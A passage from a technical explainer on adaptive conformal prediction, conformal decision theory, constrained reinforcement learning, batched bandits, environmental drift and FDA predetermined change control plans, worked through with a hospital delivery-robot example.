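Here α is the target share of misses, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. The software uses α_t in place of α when it computes the limit for trip t, so a lower α_t gives a higher limit. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

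If α_t falls below zero, the limit is infinite and the next trip can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next trip must miss.

### Why the proof survives policy updates

The proof keeps track of α_t.

- Each update moves α_t by less than γ. Below zero, the next trip is a hit, which pushes α_t up. Above 1, the next trip is a miss, which pushes it down. So α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ.
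- Let M be the number of misses in the first T trips. Adding up the T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − M).
- Rearranging gives M − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ. Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, the difference between M and αT is at most (max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ)/γ.

Dividing by T gives the bound on the average error:

|M/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ) / (γT).

ACI's bound holds for any sequence of costs, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the rule, because the proof uses only arithmetic and no probability. It still holds if the policy updates every night and the hospital opens a new ward. Split conformal prediction, by contrast, needs exchangeability, which a policy update breaks. ACI also works with a frozen policy.

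### How many misses the bound allows

With α_1 = α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the bound allows up to 0.905/0.005 = 181 misses above the 10% target. The total miss rate can therefore be at most 28% over 1,000 trips (281 misses) and 10.2% over 100,000 trips.

The formula gives the same limit for too many misses as for too few, so it overstates how many excess misses are possible in the first 1,000 trips. Since α_t starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.005, the total can be at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses above target. The limit of 181 applies to totals below target, which occur when α_t climbs towards 1 during a quiet period. That shortfall can offset excess misses later. If α_t has reached 1, the next 1,000 trips can include about 300 misses, and the total since the start will still be no more than 21 above target.

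The misses can also come in a row. At the start, there can be 23 consecutive misses before α_t drops below zero and the limit becomes infinite. After 1,800 consecutive hits, α_t has risen from 0.1 to 1, and there can be 223. Even then, misses make up only 11% of the 2,023 trips. At the fleet's 1% target with the same step size, there can be only three misses in a row at the start. After 19,800 consecutive hits, or about 40 days, there can be 203, about 40% of a day's trips.

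Such a long quiet period is extreme. When α_t is 0.9, a trip is a hit only if its cost is lower than the costs of about 90% of the past trips used for comparison. Hits could continue for weeks at that level only if costs kept falling, for example because the policy was steadily improving. After 800 hits, α_t is 0.5, which allows 112 misses in a row.

An operator could prevent this by never letting α_t rise above its starting value of 0.1. The upper half of the proof still holds, since a cap can only make the system more cautious. No stretch of trips, whenever it began, could then have more than 21 excess misses. But intervals would be wider than necessary in good periods.

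ACI can do much better on real data than its worst-case guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target miss rate of 10%, and averaged the misses over rolling 500-day windows. ACI's miss rate stayed within the range that independent random misses would produce. A fixed method's miss rate was far from the target on several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But share prices didn't react to these forecasts, while people in a corridor do react to the robots.

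### Meeting the target with useless intervals

A system can also meet the target without using any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that predicts the widest possible interval in 90% of rounds and the narrowest in the other 10%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar baseline that alternates between infinite and empty intervals in a fixed cycle.

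A method that repeatedly gives nine infinite intervals and then one empty one is useless, but its number of misses is never more than 0.9 away from the target. ACI's can be 181 away, so the useless method looks better if the long-run average is the only criterion. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that reaching the right average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time or informative intervals.

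Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) might reach its target by being too cautious at some times and too bold at others, without ever learning the right level. Bastani and colleagues raised this criticism in 2022, and Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss it in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

### Better behavior over short periods

The 2023 method runs several copies of ACI in parallel, each with a different step size. It scores each copy's level in every round, and with a 10% target, it penalizes a level that is too bold nine times as heavily as one that is too cautious by the same amount. It then picks a copy at random, favoring those with good recent scores. After a sudden change, copies with large steps soon score better, so the method picks them most often.

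Gibbs and Candès prove that this method has low regret over every period of a given length, meaning its total score is not much worse than that of a good sequence of levels chosen in hindsight. It worked well on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts. However, a good score doesn't by itself guarantee the right miss rate, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) note about a related group of methods in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*.

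Another cause of slow recovery is that the calibration set contains errors made by older models. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recomputes all the recent errors with the current model whenever new data arrive. This made intervals up to about 30% narrower than those from existing methods, with coverage close to the target. The method is fast enough only for certain kinds of regression, where a formula gives the change in each prediction when one data point is left out. For the fleet, it could correct outdated predictions of how people walk, but the people in the recordings would still have been reacting to the old policy.

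### The price of a very accurate average

Gui and colleagues ask whether one method can guarantee the long-run average on any data and still have the right miss rate in each round when the data are stable. Here, stable means that the data are independent draws from one distribution. They consider methods that always keep the average error within

A × T^(−x),

where A is a constant and x sets how fast the limit shrinks. ACI with a fixed step size has x = 1.

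In each round, they compare the method with an ideal one that misses with a probability of exactly α given everything seen so far. They then count the rounds in which one covers the outcome and the other doesn't. Even with no long-run constraint, this count must grow at least as fast as √T, because the method has to learn the right limit from data. Split conformal prediction achieves that rate. With the constraint, the best possible rate is

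T^max(1/2, x).

So the constraint doesn't affect the rate up to x = 1/2, but beyond that it worsens round-by-round coverage. Ignoring constants, the count after 10,000 rounds is about 100 at x = 1/2 and 1,000 at x = 0.75. At x = 1, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The reason is that even an ideal method misses more often in some periods than in others by chance. With a 10% target, it averages 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 30, so it exceeds 1,021 misses about a quarter of the time. ACI with the settings above never exceeds 1,021, and to stay within that limit it sometimes has to widen intervals that were already right.

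Their own method uses split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running total is about to break its limit.

- If another miss would make the total too high, it predicts an infinite interval, which can't miss.
- If another hit would make the total too low, it predicts an empty interval, which has to miss.
- Otherwise, it uses the ordinary conformal interval, calibrated on all past data.

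With A = 0.5 and x = 0.3, the total can be about 315 misses off target after 10,000 rounds, which is more than ten standard deviations, so the method almost never intervenes. With x = 0.7, the total can be about eight misses off, and the method intervenes often. This method achieves the best possible rate for every x. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, it departed less from the ideal method than ACI did under the same guarantee, even though ACI started with the correct limit.

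A hospital only needs an upper limit on misses, so deliberately causing a miss makes no sense. Gui and colleagues show that when the upper and lower limits differ, the looser one determines the rate. The hospital could therefore drop the lower limit and keep a strict upper one without worsening the rate.

These results about round-by-round coverage assume stable data, which a policy that keeps learning doesn't provide. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep intervals informative when the data drift.

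### A valid interval doesn't make a policy safe

If the software predicts at most 12 seconds for a trip and the actual figure is 10, the trip counts as a hit even though it is four seconds over the hospital's budget. A miss can also be harmless, as when a pedestrian at the far end of the corridor walks somewhere unexpected.

A robot can plan around the intervals, but that can fail too. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (*Conformal Decision Theory*, 2023) simulated a robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrians. One planner used ACI to draw regions where each person might go, then avoided them. A wrong prediction about someone far away enlarged the regions and often left the robot with nowhere to go. The robot collided with people at every ACI step size tried. Sometimes the regions grew too slowly for it to swerve in time, and sometimes it stood still and pedestrians walked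 into it.

### Controlling the harm itself

Conformal decision theory applies the same kind of update directly to the robot's decisions. The operator chooses a setting λ that makes the robot bolder as it increases, such as its maximum speed. After each round, the operator records a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t).

Here ε is the target average loss and η is the step size. For the fleet, the loss could be 1 for an over-budget trip and 0 otherwise, with ε = 1%. Interval predictions are no longer needed.

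The proof again adds up the updates, but λ needs a lower limit. With ACI, the infinite interval provides one, because it can never miss. No such option automatically exists for a robot, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system is "eventually safe". There must be a setting λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is no higher than the target. The average loss over T rounds is then at most

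ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / T.

Suppose the fleet starts at a maximum speed of 1 metre per second, never goes over budget at 0.2 metres per second or below, and uses η = 0.05. Each over-budget trip lowers the maximum speed by about 0.05, and each clean trip raises it by 0.0005. With K = 1, the guarantee allows 0.8/0.05 + 1 = 17 overruns beyond the 1% target, or 167 overruns (1.1%) over a month of 15,000 trips. As with ACI, capping the maximum speed at its starting value would extend this limit to every later period.

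The result depends heavily on the safe setting. If slow robots sometimes go over budget, but never more than ten times in 1,000 consecutive trips, then K is 1,000, the guarantee allows 1,016 excess overruns, and the monthly limit rises to 7.8%. If slow robots go over budget more than 1% of the time, there is no guarantee. Even standing still may not be safe, because a robot parked in a crowded corridor spends many seconds within half a metre of people walking past.

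Some tasks meet the assumption easily. In a simulated assembly line, the robot missed more items as the conveyor belt moved faster, so a slow enough belt was always safe. The controller kept the average failure rate within its 5% target.

In the pedestrian simulation, the target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The controller reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of four step sizes, while the ACI planner took about 25 to 27 seconds. At the smallest step size, the robot collided with someone even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. A target for average distance doesn't limit how close the robot comes at any moment. This test used only one recording, and the people in it couldn't react to the robot.

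### When safe episodes offset unsafe ones

Reinforcement learning under a safety constraint has a similar problem. Researchers usually model it as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. A common type of algorithm subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It raises the weight when the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when the policy stays below, much as ACI adjusts α_t.

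Many analyses of these algorithms add up how far each episode's policy is above or below the limit, so very cautious policies can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is a 1% overrun rate, and the fleet's policy has a rate of 2% on odd days and 0% on even days. The signed total over thirty days is zero. If only the excesses count, the total is 75 excess overruns, because the policy causes five more than the limit allows on each of the 15 odd days.

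Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) write in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that they don't consider it safe in practice to offset unsafe episodes with overly cautious ones. Driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't undo a crash in the previous one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero regret even if it is unsafe in every second episode. They trace this to the algorithms' tendency to oscillate around the best policy and converge only on average.

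Their remedy adds terms that dampen these swings. They prove that the total of the excesses alone then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess falls towards zero. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, and assumes that some policy stays strictly below the cost limit. This resembles the safe-setting assumption in conformal decision theory, though the algorithm doesn't need to be given that policy in advance.

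Newer results relax these conditions or tighten the limit, but they need something in return.

- *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) doesn't need a strictly safe policy. Its total excess grows like the square root of the number of episodes, but only when the constraints are random and not chosen by an adversary.
- *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps the total excess nearly constant by learning with a stricter limit than the real one. The extra margin shrinks over time.
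- *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) raises the price after estimated violations and doesn't lower it in return for cautious episodes. It needs costs and transitions with a simple linear structure.
- *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) chooses among existing controllers. Its limit on violations doesn't depend on how far below the budget the safest choice is. But if that distance halves, its limit on lost reward roughly doubles.

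A total that grows like a square root still allows many violations early on, when the algorithm knows least. The constants can also be very large. The linear method's bound includes a term of d³H⁴, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps per episode. With ten features and 100 steps, that term is 100 billion. If each step costs at most 1, an episode can't exceed its limit by more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out until about a billion episodes. At 500 a day, the fleet would need more than 5,000 years to run that many. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

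These results still limit a total, which is less strict than keeping every episode within the limit, as in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), or controlling the risk of every update, as in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). The second method starts from a policy already known to be safe.

### Late and missing feedback

All of these rules can adjust only after an outcome is observed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies ACI when each outcome arrives τ rounds late. With a delay of five rounds, the outcome of round 1 affects only round 6, whose outcome affects round 11, and so on, so the process splits into five separate copies of ACI that take turns.

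The bound on excess misses is therefore τ times as large. With the earlier settings, it rises from 181 to 905 for a delay of five rounds and to 7,240 for a delay of 40. Their simulations ran for 7,000 rounds, so with a delay of 40 the bound would allow every round to be a miss. The possible run of misses at the start also grows, from 23 to 115 for a delay of five.

The harm from a delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt measure the delay relative to how long past errors remain linked to future ones. This ratio explained performance well when each error resembled the previous one, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when the process switched between states. For the hospital, a one-day delay matters little if crowding changes with the seasons, but a lot if it changes by the hour.

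*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also handles delays by running separate copies of its algorithm. Its upper bound on regret grows with the cube root of the delay, so a delay eight times as long doubles the bound.

Another option is to keep a single level and update it whenever an outcome arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a guarantee for this approach, with constants that grow with the maximum delay. Suppose the hospital computes costs once a night, uses ACI with a 1% target, and all 500 trips miss on the first day. That night, α_t falls from 0.01 to about −2.5. Each day without misses then raises it by 0.025, so the software predicts infinite limits for the next 99 days. After 100 days, 500 of 50,000 trips have missed, which is exactly 1%.

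Some outcomes never arrive, and the panel-data method discards any that arrive too late. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of pending outcomes at once, as when a few staff members review video of the robots' trips.

If the operator skips missing outcomes, the guarantee covers only the trips with a record. Those may be the safer trips, because a robot that hits something may also lose its log. Counting every missing outcome as an overrun keeps the upper limit valid. But if 2% of logs go missing, the recorded loss cannot fall to a 1% target, and the controller would keep making the robots more cautious even if no trip went over budget.

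## What is lost by keeping a policy frozen between releases?

A policy that updates after every trip can use each trip's data on the next one, whereas a frozen policy can't use new data until the next release. Researchers measure what a learner loses as regret, the reward the best fixed policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. If the best fixed policy would average 0.9 points per trip and the robots average 0.8, the regret over 1,000 trips is 100 points.

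Even a policy that updates constantly has some regret, because it must try inferior options to find out that they are inferior. The loss from freezing is only the regret beyond that amount.

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for measuring this loss. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the option. For the fleet, the options could be K driving styles and each round one trip. If the learner updates after every round, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee for all possible averages grows like √(KT). Quadrupling the number of trips only doubles this regret, so the regret per trip halves.

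### Five versions for a million trips

In a batched bandit, the learner divides the rounds into M batches and can change its plan only between them. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analysed the case of two options, with clinical trials in mind. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. Apart from logarithmic factors, they found that the best guaranteed regret grows like

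√K × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

The exponent falls quickly towards one half as M increases. Leaving out √K, constants and logarithms, a million trips give these values:

| Versions | Regret grows like | At a million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^0.667 | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^0.571 | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^0.533 | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^0.516 | 1,250 |
| New version after every trip | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

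About log log T policy versions are enough to match the best rate, and no method can match it with fewer. Choosing the update times as results come in, instead of in advance, barely improves the guarantee.

So few versions suffice because they can get longer as evidence accumulates. After t trips, the learner knows the average reward of each option to within about √(K/t). An option that still looks as good as the best can therefore be worse by about that much. If the next version runs until trip t_m on evidence from the first t_{m−1} trips, it loses at most about t_m × √(K/t_{m−1}). To keep this loss at √(KT) for every version, the operator sets t_m = √T × √t_{m−1}. Starting from t_1 = √T, this gives

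t_m = T^(1−2^(−m)).

For a million trips, the first four versions end near trips 1,000, 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000. The formula never quite reaches T, so the fifth version runs to the end. At 500 trips a day, the fleet would get new versions on about days 2, 63, 356 and 843, and the last one would stay in use for more than three years.

The fifth version then loses about 1,540 in the table's units, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. Gao and colleagues' exact schedule for five versions evens out these losses by ending the versions near trips 1,250, 44,200, 263,000, 640,000 and 1,000,000.

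In a small simulation with 50,000 rounds and three options, one of which paid 0.6 on average and the others 0.5, an algorithm limited to four batches came close to the performance of UCB1, a standard algorithm that updates after every round.

Freezing a policy increases regret more when one option is clearly better than the rest. A learner that updates after every round can then keep regret growing like log T rather than √T. Matching that growth rate takes about log T versions, or roughly 14 for a million trips. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that updating after every round instead reduces regret by at most a constant factor.

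In Gao and colleagues' method, each frozen plan except the last tries every surviving option equally often, because a plan that always picked the best-looking option would collect no evidence about the others. The release gate therefore has to certify a mixture of options, and the mixture can look acceptable even when one option is bad. If ten driving styles share the trips equally, one of them could go over budget on 9% of its trips while the mixture does so on only 0.9%, provided the other nine never do.

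### The calibration bill

With the 628-trip test, five versions need about 3,100 test trips, or 0.3% of the million. A release every 1,000 trips needs 628,000, or 63%. In a stable environment, the extra 995 releases would barely improve the rate, because the five-version schedule already comes close to the best rate.

Both figures hold only if every candidate passes and every test uses the same δ. Failures and a shrinking error budget would raise the larger figure much more than the smaller one.

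An operator can't always choose the release dates. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied learners that don't control when they update, as when a clinical trial releases its data only at irregular reviews. In a stable environment, the guaranteed regret depends on how long each version runs relative to the number of rounds before it. If no version runs much longer than all its predecessors together, the guaranteed regret grows only by logarithmic factors. If one runs 100 times as long, it can be ten times as large.

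### Reinforcement learning with few policy changes

Unlike a decision in a bandit, each action in a delivery trip affects the situations that follow, so a learner has to explore sequences of actions. Theorists usually describe such a problem by its number of states S, actions A and steps per episode H.

Treating every possible policy as a separate bandit option would be infeasible. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, there are 4^1000 policies that always take the same action in a given state at a given step. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, learn how the environment works instead.

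Their algorithm runs in stages whose lengths follow almost the same formula as the bandit schedule. In each stage, it

- runs policies designed to visit each combination of step, state and action as often as possible,
- estimates from those visits how likely each action is to lead to each next state,
- uses the estimates to judge all the remaining policies at once, and discards the ones that are clearly worse.

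Qiao and colleagues' algorithm changes policy about HSA log log T times, and its regret grows like √T, where T counts steps instead of episodes. They prove that any algorithm with √T regret needs about that many changes, and that any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero needs at least about HSA policy changes.

Other researchers replace the table of states with d numerical features, and assume that the rewards and the environment's responses depend linearly on these features. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) gives a method for this setting, and *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) extends the approach to a wider class of models. The 2023 algorithm changes policy only when its information about some step has doubled.

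In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead study how many deployments it takes to find a nearly optimal policy if each one can collect a large batch of episodes. They point out that in education and healthcare, a new policy must pass internal tests before release. The table leaves out constants.

| Setting | Policy changes that suffice | Changes that any method needs | Source |
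|---|---|---|---|
| Table of states, √T regret | HSA log log T | HSA log log T | Qiao and colleagues |
| Linear model, low regret | dH log(episodes) | dH / log d | *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* |
| Wider class, low regret | dH log(episodes) | dH | *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* |
| Linear model, good final policy, no randomness | dH | dH | Huang and colleagues |
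| Linear model, good final policy, any policy | H | H, up to a logarithm | Huang and colleagues |

In the example with 100 states, four actions and ten steps, HSA is 4,000, far more than five versions. Testing that many releases at 628 trips each would take about 2.5 million trips.

Randomized policies reduce the number of deployments needed. An operator can bundle many policies into one version and draw one at random for each episode. The gate treats the bundle as a single fixed policy, so it needs only one test, though that test can miss a bad component. The number of deployments still grows with the length of the episode, because a learner that doesn't yet know how to get through the early steps can't plan how to explore the later ones. Each deployment therefore extends its knowledge by only a few steps. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient who abandons a treatment when its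 first stage fails, which leaves little data about the second.

### What the proofs cover, and what neural policies do

The proofs assume a small table of states or a model of a known form, and an environment that doesn't change. They measure lost reward and set no limit on harm during learning. Qiao and colleagues' algorithm is also impractical because it must go through every remaining policy one by one. A robot that steers by camera with a neural network meets none of the proofs' assumptions, so the evidence for such robots comes from experiments.

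Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, trained neural policies for four simulated walking and running robots with five to ten deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. Between deployments, their method learned several models of the robot's movements, trained the next policy inside those models, and kept it close to the policy that had collected the data. Existing algorithms often made no progress under the same limits.

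Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that updates after every step, needed substantially less experience than the frozen-policy method, although it used between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments. In *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021) judged the frozen-policy method's final rewards to be substantially lower than SAC's, even with ten times as much data.

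The benchmark covers 56 Atari games, six simulated robot tasks and a simulator of sepsis treatment. One network trains continuously while a frozen copy chooses the actions, and a rule decides when to replace the copy. Replacing it every 1,000 steps worked surprisingly well and clearly beat the rules that theory recommends, which wait until the agent has gathered enough new information. The best rule overall compared the internal features of the two networks and replaced the copy once those features differed enough.

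For the hospital, though, 1,000 steps is only about one trip, if a robot makes one decision a second and a trip takes fifteen minutes. At that rate, the deployments in Matsushima and colleagues' experiments would correspond to roughly 110 to 220 trips, still fewer than the 628 that one release test needs. Neither study shows how a neural policy would perform if each version stayed in use for months, and simulated robots don't share corridors with people.

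### When the environment drifts

The five-version schedule keeps one version in service for three years, which makes sense only if the best driving style is the same in the third year as in the first.

In the worst case Qiao and Wu consider, an adversary chooses the rewards, and the learner is still compared with the best single option. Regret then grows with the square root of the sum of the squared version lengths. Ignoring constants and the number of options, that is 1,000 for a million one-trip versions and about 31,600 for a release every 1,000 trips. For the five-version schedule, it is about 645,000 out of a possible million, so the guarantee is almost empty.

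Real hospitals are not that hostile. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) studies the middle ground, where average rewards can change but only by a limited total amount V. V is the largest change in any option's average reward from one round to the next, added up over all rounds. If one driving style's average falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a new ward opens and later returns to 0.9, that alone adds 0.6 to V. The comparison is also stricter, because the learner is measured against the best option at each moment, not against a single option for the whole period.

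Their method is an ordinary learning algorithm that discards everything it knows at regular intervals and starts again. The best interval is about

Δ = (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3).

The length of the restart interval, Δ, balances two losses. Each restart means learning from scratch, which adds a loss of about √(KΔ) per interval, or T√(K/Δ) in total. Longer intervals leave the policy relying on more outdated data, which adds about ΔV in total. Setting the two equal gives a total loss that grows as T^(2/3) when K and V are fixed.

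Take a million trips, and leave out the factor that depends on K, which is about 1.1 for two driving styles.

- If V = 1, the interval is 10,000 trips, or 20 days of the fleet's work.
- If V = 8, the interval is 2,500 trips, or five days.

If the environment changes eight times as much, the best interval between releases is four times shorter. Regret grows as (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the amount of change, and no method can improve on that rate. In the table's units, regret is about 10,000 for V = 1 and 20,000 for V = 8, compared with 1,000 in a stable environment.

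Besbes and colleagues simulated two options whose average rewards rose and fell in waves, with V = 3. As they increased T from 3,000 to 40,000, regret grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of two thirds. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that regret grows in proportion to T if V does, so no update schedule can then make the average loss disappear.

The formula gives the operator a rough idea of how quickly evidence goes out of date, but it is meant for deciding how often to discard old data, not how often to release a new policy. Besbes and colleagues' learner still updates after every round within each interval, so freezing the policy for the whole interval would lose more. One 628-trip test per interval would use 6% of the trips at V = 1 and 25% at V = 8. With 5% of the traffic, the test would take 25 days, longer than either interval, so a new version's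 training data would be out of date before that version was released.

The operator also has to know V in advance. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) refines the analysis of fixed-interval restarts, but its best schedule still requires knowing the amount of change. In reinforcement learning, V also includes changes in how the environment responds. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests web agents as websites change, adds the total change in rewards to H times the total change in the environment's responses, because a small change at one step can affect every later step. With H = 900 steps per trip, a total change of 0.001 in the probabilities of what happens next adds as much to V as a total change of 0.9 in rewards.

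Another approach is to restart learning only when there are signs of a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) adds a change detector to a learner designed for stable conditions. In simulations with slow, continuous drift, this combination performed best when the drift was small. When the drift was larger, a method that weighted recent data more heavily did better, although it was given the true amount of change. Large drift can make the learner's estimates useless before the detector has enough evidence to restart it.

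### How a certificate lapses while the policy stays frozen

Drift affects safety as well as reward. Freezing a policy prevents only the shift that updating it would cause, so a frozen version's certificate can still become invalid when the hospital changes.

An operator who can put an upper bound on how fast the drift happens can give each certificate an expiry date. Suppose changes in the hospital can raise a version's overrun rate by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. A version certified at 1% could then be at 1.5% after 50 days. To stay within 1% for those 50 days, it would have to be certified at 0.5%, which takes 598 clean trips instead of 299. If the test lasts 25 days, up to half of the 50 days has passed by release.

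This doesn't help with sudden changes. A newly opened ward can use up the whole allowance in one morning, so the operator also needs an alarm. The operator can reverse the running evidence score from early stopping to detect a rise in the overrun rate. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the operator multiplies the score by 0.97/0.99 after each clean trip and by 3 after each overrun, and raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

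If the rate is 3%, a score that starts at 1 reaches the detection threshold after roughly 250 trips, or about half a day. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A score tuned to detect a rate of 1.5% needs nearly 3,000 trips, or about six days, during which the fleet would cause around 44 overruns instead of the 29 that the limit allows.

Clean trips also push the score towards zero, so it would react slowly after a long quiet period. The operator can reset it to 1 every week, but each reset adds a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

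Retesting a frozen version takes little extra work, because its ordinary deliveries serve as fresh calibration trips. If it fails the retest, finding a replacement is harder, because the previous version was also certified under the old conditions. Until the engineers have a version that passes under the new conditions, the hospital may have to slow the robots down or give some deliveries back to human porters.

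## What do regulators and operators do in practice?

So far, the hospital has set its own rules for the release gate. In many fields, a regulator decides when a changed system counts as new and what its maker must show before using it. Regulators wrote most of these rules for products that stay the same after approval, and are now adapting them to systems that learn.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

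A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device sold in the United States normally needs the FDA's permission to sell the changed version, which it requests in a new marketing submission. A device that retrained every month could need twelve submissions a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

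The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is the August 2025 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations*, which has the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including whether people or software will carry it out, how often, and whether every device gets the same update;
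- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

The recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer must follow its approved plan. If it departs from the plan, the FDA will generally regard the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and can have it seized.

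A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device has to keep its intended use. The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow this is. A plan for software that analyses photographs of skin lesions lets the manufacturer add any smartphone whose camera meets a stated minimum, but adding a thermal camera or offering a version for patients instead of doctors would need a new submission. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

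In another example, software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must file a new submission to add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

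### What the manufacturer has to test

The manufacturer runs the tests on data it collects itself. The FDA recommends that the test data be independent of the training data, generally come from different hospitals, and be inaccessible to the developers while they build the model. A manufacturer that wants to reuse test data should explain how it will keep its developers from learning too much about them. The FDA doesn't prescribe a method for this, but the test-reuse procedures of Feng, Pennello and colleagues were designed for the same problem.

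The manufacturer has to compare each new version with both the last version and the original device. The comparison with the original protects against bio-creep, the buildup of small losses over successive updates. If the plan allows a loss of five percentage points against the original, the total allowed loss is still five points after ten updates. Similarly, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing device has to compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not with one that the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

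In the FDA's intensive-care example, the false-alarm rate has to fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original device catches 90% of unstable patients, the margin is five points and the test allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model. If we treat the original's 90% as known, a new model that is exactly as good needs about 280 cases of real instability to have an 80% chance of passing. If one patient in fifty becomes unstable, the manufacturer would have to monitor about 14,000 patients. It could save time by selecting records of unstable patients, but it would still need ordinary patients to measure false alarms.

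This is fresh calibration if the test cases are new, and it comes with a tolerated error rate, much like δ. But the test limits an average, such as sensitivity, not the chance that the next patient is harmed. The FDA sets no standard sample size or error rate, and it recommends no error budget for a manufacturer that retrains and tests twenty times. It asks manufacturers how they will choose the sample size and error rate, and its reviewers decide whether the answer is good enough. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It can test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable for a broken sensor, but it leaves some room for a version to pass by luck on the second try.

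The FDA doesn't set a duration for a test either. The manufacturer saves the time it would have spent on a new submission but still needs time to collect the cases.

Recorded data can't show how people react to a new version. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers whether testing on a database is enough or whether the tests need to include people using the device. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events.

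The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the device automatically, even continuously, and suggests limiting how far such updates can go. But the manufacturer still has to follow the approved testing protocol, so in effect the software would have to run the release gate itself. None of the FDA's worked examples describes such a device.

### The EU's exception for systems that continue to learn

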